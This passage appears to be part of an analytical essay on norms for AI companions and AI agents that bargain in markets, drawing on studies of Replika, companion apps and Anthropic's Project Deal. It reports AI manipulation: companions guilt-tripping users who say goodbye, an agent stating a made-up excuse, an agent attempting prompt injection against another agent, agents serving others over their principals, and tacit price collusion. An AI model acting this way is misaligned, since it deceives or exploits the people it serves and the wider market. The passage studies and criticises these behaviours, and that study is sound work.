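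The same behaviour can therefore be right in one role and wrong in another. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot declines to discuss her personal life and suggests she look for help elsewhere. This response seems reasonable from a maths tutor but inappropriate from a mental health screener. For similar reasons, they would limit how far an AI tutor can act as a friend, especially to children, and would hold AI therapists to strict boundaries.

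Some norms transfer from humans to AI better than others. An AI companion can respond to a user's needs at any hour without getting tired. But Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems have no feelings, so the companion has no welfare for the user to look after. Mutual care and shared vulnerability therefore don't carry over, and neither does reciprocity, since the user can't do the companion a favour in return. Earp and colleagues think paid professional care is a closer match than friendship, because a nurse's patient already knows that somebody is paying for the help.

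The company behind an AI companion complicates the relationship. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. The parents pay the nanny, who looks after the child and asks the child for nothing in return. If the family can no longer afford her, loving parents will prepare the child for the change, and the nanny may want to help. An AI provider's role doesn't include this kind of concern for the user, yet the provider can alter the companion or switch it off.

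This creates a dilemma about honesty. If the app keeps reminding the user that her companion is a commercial product, she may feel that it doesn't really care about her. If it rarely reminds her, she may disclose things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

The model describes what people expect of each other but doesn't show that these expectations are justified, so it gives an evaluator only candidate norms.

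### When Replika changed its companions

In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered erotic messages with "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. Mood did not shift in a similar way at the same time in 2022, or after another Replika update.

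This is good evidence that the change upset many users, but weaker evidence about how badly it harmed them. Unhappy people are more likely to post, and the researchers counted posts rather than clinically assessing users. When they checked 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Those who imagined that it had turned cold rated their expected mourning at about 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the imagined company also let users restore the old version, the rating for a cold companion fell to 39. Replika had done something similar in March 2023, when it gave the feature back to people who had joined before February.

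The attachment behind these reactions can be strong. In a survey of 101 Replika users, also recruited on Reddit, respondents felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Users recruited there are probably more attached than average.

An evaluator can criticise how Replika made the change under any row of the table. A partner owes an explanation, a therapist prepares her patient for a change, and a decent company warns customers before it removes a feature they have paid for. The decision to remove the feature is easier to defend, because the company had to keep sexual content away from children. However, it could have done this with age checks and kept the feature for adults.

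### Pressure at goodbye

Users often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps reply. They used GPT-4o to play the user in short, casual conversations and sent each app 200 farewells. Two of the researchers read the replies.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret, and others described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, never used such pressure, so companies can evidently build companions without it.

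One experiment then tested whether the pressure works. 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After a plain goodbye, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion claimed to have one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than a plain goodbye did.

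The researchers' analysis pointed to curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, as the reasons participants stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. These people were following an old norm against walking out on someone who is still talking. The apps benefit from that norm but do not follow its counterpart, which is to let people go once they have said goodbye.

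Competition may not fix this. In another experiment, people who read a clingy or coercive reply said they would be more likely to quit the app, but a reply hinting at a secret, the tactic that had kept people longest, had no such effect. Still, the experiments used single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and an extra minute is a small loss. They don't show how repeated pressure affects someone who has used a companion for a year.

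On an interactive fiction app, a user might enjoy a scene in which a villain blocks the door. The audit's conversations were small talk, so they can't be excused as fiction.

### Loneliness and dependence

Results from longer studies are mixed. Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which the adults they had surveyed talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from its internal activations. The model's behaviour ranged from being cold and formal to joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user's life.

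In the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet the warmer models left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Participants became most attached to moderately warm models. Four weeks of conversation produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

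These results give developers a reason to distrust users' first impressions. A company that trains its companion on what users like in a brief chat will overestimate how much they'll enjoy that warmth a month later. Four weeks is still a short time, though, and the researchers assigned people a companion they might never have sought.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more engaged with chatbots reported lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The associations were small and don't show which caused which, since someone whose friends have moved away may both see fewer people and talk more to a chatbot.

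Some evidence weighs against treating AI companions as inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The average may also hide opposite effects. According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions can relieve loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard, but heavy, dependent use can worsen it, particularly for users with little human support. Those users may also be the ones companions could help most.

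### Comfort, practice or a relationship for its own sake

Because the borrowed norms conflict, an evaluator has to ask what a companion is for. One answer is comfort, as when a widower wants somebody to talk to at night. Another is practice for human relationships. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises a study in which interviewed users described both emotional validation and chances to rehearse social interaction. A third answer is that the relationship is valuable in itself, as a friendship is.

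Some practices fail whichever purpose she accepts, while others depend on the choice:

| Practice | Comfort | Practice for human relationships | Valued for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at goodbye | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Passing confidences to advertisers | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Changing the companion's personality without warning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Denying that it is an AI to a user who sincerely asks | Fails | Fails | Fails |
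| Endless patience and agreement | Helps | Fails | Disputed |
| Simulated bad moods | Fails | Can help | Disputed |
| Steering the user towards other people | Optional | Essential | Disputed |

A companion that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye makes people who came for comfort feel guilty. It also gives users who are practising social skills a poor example of how friends say goodbye, and a relationship is hardly worth having for its own sake if the user stays only because they were tricked. People confide less in a companion once they expect it to pass on what they say. A sudden change of personality takes away what the user relied on, whether that was comfort, a steady practice partner or the companion itself.

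A companion that denies being an AI fails the user, though this failure is the least obvious because the illusion might comfort her. The comfort would last only until she found out, and she might plan her life around a person who doesn't exist. An evaluator needn't object when a character in a story claims to be human, because a user who chose the story knows that he isn't.

Whether an AI companion should be endlessly patient depends on the user. Endless patience suits a widower who wants company at night, but it would mislead a shy teenager, whose future friends will sometimes be tired, busy or wrong. Earp and colleagues worry that such companions may make people less forgiving of one another. A companion that is occasionally unavailable or irritable, as they suggest, might keep users' expectations closer to normal, but it would be a worse product for the widower.

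Zhang and colleagues' results bear on whether a companion needs to steer users towards other people to comfort them. If time with companions displaces time with people, a companion that comforts a user but never mentions her friends could leave her worse off after a year. A developer could reasonably have the companion occasionally suggest calling someone, and let users switch this off.

Adult users are usually the best judges of the purpose. An app could ask a user what she wants from it and change its behaviour accordingly, as long as it followed the rules that apply to every purpose. Letting the company decide is riskier, because it may earn less from a companion designed to encourage users to spend time with their friends.

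### What lawmakers have done

California and New York have started to regulate AI companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and send reminders every three hours to users known to be minors. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025 and has similar rules on disclosure and suicide.

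Both states went further in 2026. In September, California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. On 28 October, New York's governor signed S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18.

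According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the New York law covers conversational AI systems generally, not just apps like Replika, with narrow exemptions for purposes such as customer service. It also protects any user whose age the company hasn't checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. LaCasse adds in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one way of proving age must not involve a government ID.

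*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery and the use of what a child has confided among the restricted features. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo objects to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, a behavior similar to the guilt-inducing farewells in the audit.

Each rule seems to borrow from an older context:

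| Rule | State | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the companion is an AI | Both | Consumer protection |
| Have a procedure for suicidal users | Both | Health care and crisis lines |
| Remind minors to take a break | California | Gambling and video games |
| Assess risks and submit to an audit | California | Product safety and accounting |
| Check users' ages | New York | Sales of alcohol |
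| Don't simulate emotions for children | New York | Protection of children from adults who feign friendship |
| Limit the use of a child's confidences | New York | Data protection |

New York's rule on confidences departs furthest from the norms of friendship. It restricts an AI companion from remembering what a child has told it, although a good friend or therapist would remember. The state does this because the companion is a company's product, and the company could use the child's secrets to keep her talking.

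These laws settle more questions for children than for adults. An adult in New York who proves her age can still use a companion that simulates sadness when she leaves, although the farewell experiments found that such tactics work on adults. None of the rules in the table would have required Replika to warn users before changing their companions. A legislature could borrow from therapy and require companies to give notice, an explanation and, where safe, a period in which users can keep the old version.

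### Whether friendship is the wrong standard

A defender of AI companions could object to applying the norms of friendship to them. Many of those norms exist because human friends have limited time, need support themselves and can be hurt. If a chatbot has no needs, its user has no reason to take turns, return favours or apologise for ringing at three in the morning. This may be the whole attraction for somebody with severe social anxiety, and holding her companion to the standards of a human friend could remove what makes it useful. Prégent would add that those standards have no authority outside the context in which they developed.

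The user is still human and can become attached, confide too much and grieve, whatever is or isn't happening inside the chatbot. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an analysis of 582 Reddit posts in which Replika users felt that their companion had needs of its own that they had to attend to. These users had applied the duties of friendship to a chatbot on their own, and the company stood to gain from their efforts.

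Both sides are partly right, because different norms of friendship protect different people. Some, such as keeping secrets, being honest and not exploiting affection, protect the person who confides. The reasons for these norms apply fully to the user of an AI companion, so the companion's provider should observe them. Other norms, such as not asking for too much, protect the friend who listens. If the listener has no needs, the user can ignore these, and the provider shouldn't design a companion that makes her feel bound by them.

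This division doesn't settle how far to protect adults from what they want. Suppose a user who knows exactly what her companion is asks for one that gets jealous and begs her to stay, because she finds it romantic. The provider has to weigh her vulnerability against her informed choice. It could agree but make the jealousy easy to switch off, and check occasionally that she still wants it. Making jealousy the default would be harder to justify, since most users never asked for it.

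## Markets in which AI agents deal with each other

When one AI agent buys for a person and another sells for a firm, they can agree on the price, delivery date and refund terms without any human reading their messages, whereas the user of an AI companion can read what it writes to her.

Businesses have gone further than consumers in using agents to negotiate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate and close supplier contracts, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them. A person may still negotiate for the supplier. Car buyers can use CarEdge's automated tools to negotiate with dealerships. Meta's Muse can also negotiate for its user, but Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, expects the larger change to come when consumers' agents deal directly with the other side's agents. Most of the evidence about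 such markets comes from simulations and from trials among one company's staff.

### What human bargaining norms rely on

The context is clearly commerce, which has old norms about haggling. People follow these norms partly because they have reputations to protect, have limited time and can be embarrassed, and because most of them bargain about equally well. Perhaps none of these reasons applies to AI agents.

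Bluffing is the clearest case. A buyer may tell a car dealer that she can't go above $9,000 when she can. Many people tolerate this, and the professional rules for American lawyers ordinarily don't treat a claim about what a client would accept as a statement of material fact. People don't accept lies about a car's mileage. They accept bluffs because both sides expect and can discount them, and because embarrassment keeps them moderate. A buyer who storms out looks foolish if she returns ten minutes later, but embarrassment doesn't stop an agent from doing this repeatedly. An agent may also say false things that nobody wanted it to say. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving house.

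The usual norm is that a buyer who reveals the most she would pay has only herself to blame. This is reasonable if keeping quiet is easy and the seller can only guess. But an agent often has its limit written in its instructions, and the other side can try to extract it. One way is prompt injection, which means writing text that another model will wrongly treat as an instruction. The nearest human equivalent is probably bribing the other side's lawyer. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article, describes more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, ran to study their tactics. In one of them, an agent tried prompt injection to make its counterpart disclose private information.

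Human buyers and sellers are also free to walk away at any time. If they have spent an afternoon negotiating, leaving wastes that time, and neither side wants to haggle forever. An agent loses very little by haggling for another hour, so the other side learns less about what it wants when it threatens to leave.

Limited time also explains why people rarely make many offers at once. Someone who bids on three flats knows she'll have to disappoint two sellers if all three accept. An agent could bid on two hundred flats, leaving sellers unable to tell which offers are serious. Booking agents could similarly hold most of a town's restaurant tables.

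### Dividing 80 dollars

Suppose a woman's agent wants to buy a refurbished laptop from a shop's agent. She will pay up to $300, and the shop will accept as little as $220. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $80 to divide. At a price *p*, she gains 300 − *p* and the shop gains *p* − 220. Two explicit rules forbid both agents from lying and from going beyond their principals' limits.

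Her agent opens at $180 and the shop's agent at $340. If they make equal concessions, they meet at $260. If her agent is less skilled and concedes $5 for every $3 the shop's agent concedes, they meet at $280. If either agent reveals its limit, the other can hold out for a price close to that limit.

| What happens | Price | Buyer gains | Shop gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concessions | $260 | $40 | $40 |
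| The buyer's agent concedes faster | $280 | $20 | $60 |
| The buyer's agent reveals her limit | $299 | $1 | $79 |
| The shop's agent reveals its minimum | $221 | $79 | $1 |

Both agents follow both rules in every row, so an evaluator who only compared their messages with the rules would find no violations.

The shop's agent doesn't have to ask for the limit directly. Starting from a range of $220 to $400, it can ask whether she would consider $310, then keep asking about the middle of whatever range remains. Eight truthful answers are enough to find her limit to within a dollar. A person questioned this way by a salesman would probably notice the pattern by the third question.

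Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows that telling both agents to split the gains equally can fail because they may have different estimates of what the product is worth to the buyer. Suppose the shop's agent infers from her past purchases that she would pay $340. It proposes $280, halfway between the shop's minimum of $220 and $340. Her agent knows that her limit is $300, so if it also knows the shop's minimum, it insists on $260. If neither gives way, they lose a sale that would have helped both sides. Xie argues that verification can save such a sale only if it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the shop's agent follows an equal-split rule wouldn't help here, because the agents disagree about her limit.

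### How agents bargain in experiments

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models as both buyers and sellers. They collected the retail prices of 100 real cars, electronic devices and properties, had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale prices, and used 50 of the products in the main experiment. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from well below wholesale to 1.2 times retail. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

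The experiment produced something like the third row of the laptop table. The researchers had told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then based their offers on the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. If the shop advertised the laptop at $250, the woman's $300 budget would be as high, relative to the price, as the highest in the experiment, and her agent might pay $290 for a laptop she could have bought online for $250. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's newer ones never overpaid in this way. Other agents kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated its final price, until the rounds ran out, instead of walking away.

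Unequal skill mattered as well. Compared with negotiations that had DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, weaker models paid it up to 2.1% more when buying and received 9.5% less from it on average when selling. These percentages come from only 39 negotiations with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so the properties affect them far more than the electronics do. All nine models are well behind current ones. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes such as overpaying, but one side can still have a better model than the other.

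In Project Deal, AI agents traded people's actual possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack, with $100 each and no human intervention. Anthropic ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

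For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12, but the employees didn't seem to notice them. They rated deals by the two models as almost exactly equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A person who haggles badly can learn from seeing a friend pay less. Many of these employees couldn't tell which model had done better for them even after seeing their results from all four runs, so a customer who sees only one result has little chance of noticing a bad deal.

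Revealing a limit did less harm in this market. One employee's agent announced that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. The seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike and accepted $65. The seller's agent could have held out for more, but these agents represented colleagues in a friendly trial. Anthropic warns that agents working for corporations may have very different incentives.

Anthropic ran a more controlled trial in September 2026, in which 201 employees sent agents to swap books. *Project Swap* (2026) reports that after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their people, so better bargaining norms would have fixed only a small part of the shortfall.

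Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that some cooperative agents knowingly took books that the employees they represented liked less, so that everyone would get one. That is generous, but the employees give something up and may not have agreed to it. In Vaccaro's negotiations, warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. The two results differ, but neither gives a user much reason to want a ruthless agent.

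A buyer's other protection is competition, since an agent that bargains badly can still do well by comparing shops. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and one or two extras, such as parking, and valued a complete order at twice its average price and an incomplete one at nothing. A customer who paid the average price of $20 for dinner therefore gained $20 if she got everything she wanted, but lost $20 if the restaurant lacked the parking she needed.

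When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. But the agents compared offers poorly. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. If real agents behave like this, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from charging less. However, the agents in this market couldn't learn from earlier purchases, and developers could presumably tell an agent to wait for several offers.

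### Norms from the purposes of a market

Since the human norms don't carry over reliably, an evaluator can reason from purposes, as Nissenbaum did for the politician's website. This is easier here than in the case of the agent in the block of flats, because people have long agreed on several purposes of markets. Markets are meant to let people exchange things voluntarily, leave both sides better off, and produce prices from which everyone else can learn how costly or scarce something is.

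Voluntary exchange rules out prompt injection, because a buyer hasn't agreed to a price that someone else made her agent accept. It also requires that either side be free to leave.

The principle of mutual gain suggests that an agent shouldn't close a deal when it has good reason to think the other principal would be better off without the deal. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the weakest buying agent went over its budget in about 12% of cases. If the shop's agent knows that the woman's limit is $300, it shouldn't accept a mistaken offer of $320 from her agent. Courts already refuse to enforce some contracts when one side knew that the other had made a serious mistake.

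Prices are informative only if offers are honest, so an agent shouldn't invent a rival bid or make an offer it won't honour. A buyer's agent should also compare several offers before accepting one.

It is less clear from the purposes whether agents should be allowed to bluff about a limit. If her agent claims that $215 is its maximum and the shop's agent believes it, both lose a good sale. A stricter rule would let agents keep their limits secret but not lie about them. An agent could easily follow this rule, since it can refuse to answer without embarrassment. But buyers with low limits would be happy to state them, so an agent that stayed silent would seem to have a high one. The rule would work better if agents never discussed their limits.

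None of these norms corrects for unequal skill. At $280 the exchange is voluntary, both sides gain and nobody has lied. Only the general value of fairness counts against that price, and people disagree about whether fairness requires equal bargaining power. Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers looked to the rules for human brokers. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Certification would set a minimum standard but wouldn't stop a firm from using a much better agent. Vaccaro notes that powerful models could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, or could widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

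### Prices based on inferred need

Suppose the woman's old laptop breaks the night before a deadline. Her agent tells the shop's agent that she needs a replacement by morning, and the shop's agent infers that she would now pay $450 and asks for $440.

Part of the problem is the flow of information. Her agent disclosed the deadline to arrange delivery, and the shop's agent used it to set the price. The five parameters describe the disclosure but not this later use, so the case supports Datta's proposal for a sixth. The higher price also serves the market's purposes badly. The laptop is no scarcer than it was yesterday, so other buyers and sellers learn nothing useful from the $440 price, and her consent is less free because her deadline makes it hard to walk away. A same-night delivery fee that everyone pays would be different, because it reflects a real cost.

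Personalised prices can also help buyers. Suppose a shop buys laptops for $220 each, and one customer will pay $300 for a laptop and another only $240. If the shop has to choose one price, it earns $80 by charging $300 and selling one laptop, but only $40 by charging $240 and selling two. It therefore charges $300, and the poorer customer goes without. With personal prices of $295 and $235, the shop earns $90 and each customer pays $5 less than they were willing to.

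Xie cites a field experiment from which Dubé and Misra estimated that personalised prices would raise a firm's profit by 19% compared with the best single price, and that more than 60% of customers would pay less. But customers as a group would lose 23% of their gains from buying, because those who paid more would lose more than the others saved.

An evaluator could therefore allow personal discounts from a public price but forbid personal increases above it. The woman with the deadline would pay the advertised $250, plus the delivery fee. A shop could evade this rule by advertising an inflated price and giving nearly everyone a discount, so the public price would have to be one that many customers pay.

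Sellers also have their own reason for restraint. Xie describes a study by Anderson and Simester of customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers. Reputation can still restrain a seller in a market of agents, but only if customers find out what others paid. A buyer's agent should therefore report the public price along with the price it agreed to.

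### Collusion without an agreement

Competing sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the others to match any price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of AI agents colluded. Simple arithmetic shows why speed makes collusion easier.

Suppose two shops sell the same laptop, which costs each shop $220, and a total of 100 customers a week will pay up to $300 for it. If both shops charge $300, each sells 50 laptops and earns $4,000 a week. If one cuts its price to $299, it sells all 100 and earns $7,900 a week until the other matches its price. After that, each earns $3,950 a week.

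If the rival takes a week to notice the price cut, the shop gains an extra $3,900 and then loses $50 a week, so it stays ahead for 78 weeks. If the rival's agent matches the cut within an hour, the shop gains only about $23 before it starts losing $50 a week. An agent that works this out won't cut the price, and neither will its rival. The agents don't have to communicate for this to happen, and no human at either shop has to intend it.

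Customers then get none of the $80, and the price no longer reflects the cost. The practice fails the market's purposes even though each agent has only set a price and watched a competitor, as shopkeepers have always done. As with the restaurant tables, an evaluator has to look at the whole market to see the harm.

A norm against it would also be hard to write for individual agents. Forbidding an agent to match price cuts would be absurd, because matching cuts is normally how competition helps customers. A regulator could instead limit each shop to one price change a day. Undercutting would then bring in about $557 before the rival responded, and the shop that undercut would stay ahead for 11 weeks. The rule would also delay price cuts that shops wanted to make for good reasons, and it wouldn't help much if the shops were patient. A third shop with a lower price would help customers more,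 provided that the customers' agents contacted it.

### What existing law settles

A market of agents is still commerce, and contract, consumer and competition law already govern much of it, so a lawyer might object that it needs no theory of norms. In most American states, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A shop that lies about a laptop's condition is liable whether a salesman or an agent wrote the lie. Competing firms that agree on prices break the law even if they use software to carry out the agreement. Anthropic overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

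But the law leaves open many of the questions in the laptop sale. Contract law doesn't generally require a fair division of the $80, and it tolerates a good deal of bluffing. European consumer law requires a business to tell a customer when it has used automated decision-making to personalise a price, but if the notice goes to her agent, she may never see it. In the United States and Europe, firms with matching prices generally break competition law only if they have agreed or coordinated in some way, so two shops whose agents merely watch and match each other's prices may not break it.

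Whether a business may turn away a customer's agent is also unsettled, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, asks whether a car dealership should be able to refuse to negotiate with a buyer's independent agent. A dealership that used its own agent but refused to deal with the buyer's would keep the advantage in bargaining skill for itself. A norm of reciprocity would fit the purposes of a market better. Under that norm, a seller that bargains through an agent would accept buyers who do the same, unless a particular agent had misbehaved.

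AI companies are already trying to fill some of these gaps. Colliander relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how an agent can press its client's case and still respect a reasonable outcome. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea is for the user to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, like a power of attorney. It could prove that the woman authorised her agent to spend $300, but the shop's agent should see only the proof that she authorised the final price, because the whole document would reveal her limit.

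## Whether favouring existing norms is a status-quo bias

Contextual integrity protects an entrenched norm until somebody gives good reasons for departing from it. Diamantis points out that Nissenbaum wrote in 2004 of a "presumption in favor of status quo". Psychologists use a similar term, "status-quo bias", for an error, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. People can have good reasons to keep an existing arrangement, so their preference for it is a bias only to the extent that it goes beyond those reasons.

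### Three reasons to keep a norm

A norm that has lasted is some evidence of what works. If medical confidentiality had done more harm than good, physicians and patients would probably have noticed and changed it. A physician who wants to share records with researchers may not know every reason for the norm, but its age suggests that it has some. This is roughly what Nissenbaum meant by a settled rationale. The evidence is weaker if the people the norm hurt had no power to change it, or if conditions have since changed.

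People also rely on norms. Patients tell their physicians things they would otherwise keep to themselves because they trust the clinic's confidentiality rules. A clinic that later relaxes those rules lets these patients down, even if the new rules are better. Reliance can be a reason to keep even an arbitrary norm. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but no driver should switch sides alone, because other drivers rely on the norm. A clinic can avoid much of the problem by announcing a new rule in advance and applying it only to new records.

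The third defence is that when the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the change, as Nissenbaum proposes. This is often fair, because a company usually knows the most about its new product and stands to gain from it. It is less fair when a small patients' group wants a change that a large hospital chain opposes, because the hospital chain is better placed to produce the evidence. In both cases, the rule only determines who should collect the evidence, and gives no reason to think the old norm is better.

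### How confident an evaluator has to be

A simple model shows how these reasons can justify a presumption and where a bias would begin. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an entrenched norm is sound with probability *p*. Breaking a sound norm costs *L*, and leaving a bad one gains *G*. Keeping the norm counts as zero. An evaluator should then depart from the norm when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. With *L* = 10 and *G* = 20:

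| Probability that the norm is sound | Expected gain from departing, (1 − *p*)*G* | Expected cost of departing, *pL* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | Keep the norm |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Depart from it |

The two sides are equal when *p* is *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is two-thirds here. An evaluator who is 80% confident in the norm should therefore keep it, and she can do so without being biased. If she is only 50% confident and still keeps it, she gives up an expected gain of 5. Unless she can name another reason to keep it that is worth at least that much, she is favouring the norm because it exists.

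Reliance can be such a reason. If many patients would feel betrayed, *L* might be 25 instead of 10. The expected loss from departing at 50% would then be 12.5, so she should keep the norm after all. The burden of proof matters only when the two sides are about equal.

Nissenbaum's 2019 standard, which favours whichever practice is morally better, fits the rule above. But her 2004 demand for "powerful reasons" seems to require that the gain exceed the loss by some margin, and that margin needs its own justification.

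An evaluator still has to estimate *p*, and that estimate can easily be biased, since a norm may seem sound simply because it is familiar.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord describe a study of electricity customers in California that suggests how strongly familiarity can affect people's choices. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, including the service they already had. In a group with very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% kept their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the first group's service. The results may have other explanations, since people who are used to power cuts may already own generators. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study can be explained away, but they think the evidence as a whole suggests that status quo bias is widespread.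 This is a problem for evaluators who survey people about what is appropriate, because the answers may partly reflect what the respondents are used to.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way of detecting the bias. Someone who thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad as well, she has to explain why the present value can't be improved. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

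The test works because a parameter can usually take many values, and a small change in either direction would make things worse at only a few of them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of these. Bostrom and Ord use the test mainly on people who oppose raising human intelligence by genetic engineering. Few of these opponents would want to lower it, so they need to explain why the current level is about right.

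The same test applies to medical confidentiality. Suppose twenty people at a clinic, including nurses and clerks, can open a patient's record without asking the patient, and an evaluator opposes giving ten medical researchers the same access. If she would not prefer to remove access from ten of the staff either, she has to explain why twenty people with access is better than both thirty and ten.

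She could say that the clinic reached this number by adjusting it whenever patients or staff complained. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument for some biological traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, which evolution has probably adjusted well. But they warn that a trait can outlast the environment it suited. A sweet tooth helped people when food was scarce and harms them now that sweet food is always nearby. Likewise, if the clinic settled on twenty people when it kept its records in a locked cabinet, the number may be wrong for records that an AI agent can search in a second.

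She could also appeal to the burden of changing. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. They add that people easily overstate this burden, which occurs once, while the benefits last. She could also cite risk, but uncertainty alone doesn't favour the existing rule, since a change may also turn out better than anyone expected. For risk to justify keeping the rule, the expected losses from changing it have to be greater than the expected gains, as in the model.

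Patients' reliance on the existing norm gives the evaluator a reason against only one of the two changes. Patients who confided in their physician when twenty people could read the record have grounds to complain if the clinic gives ten more people access, but hardly any if it removes access for ten. To oppose the removal, the evaluator needs a different reason, such as that nurses who can't read a chart make mistakes. She passes the test if she has a good reason against each change, and fails if she can only say that the clinic has always done it this way.

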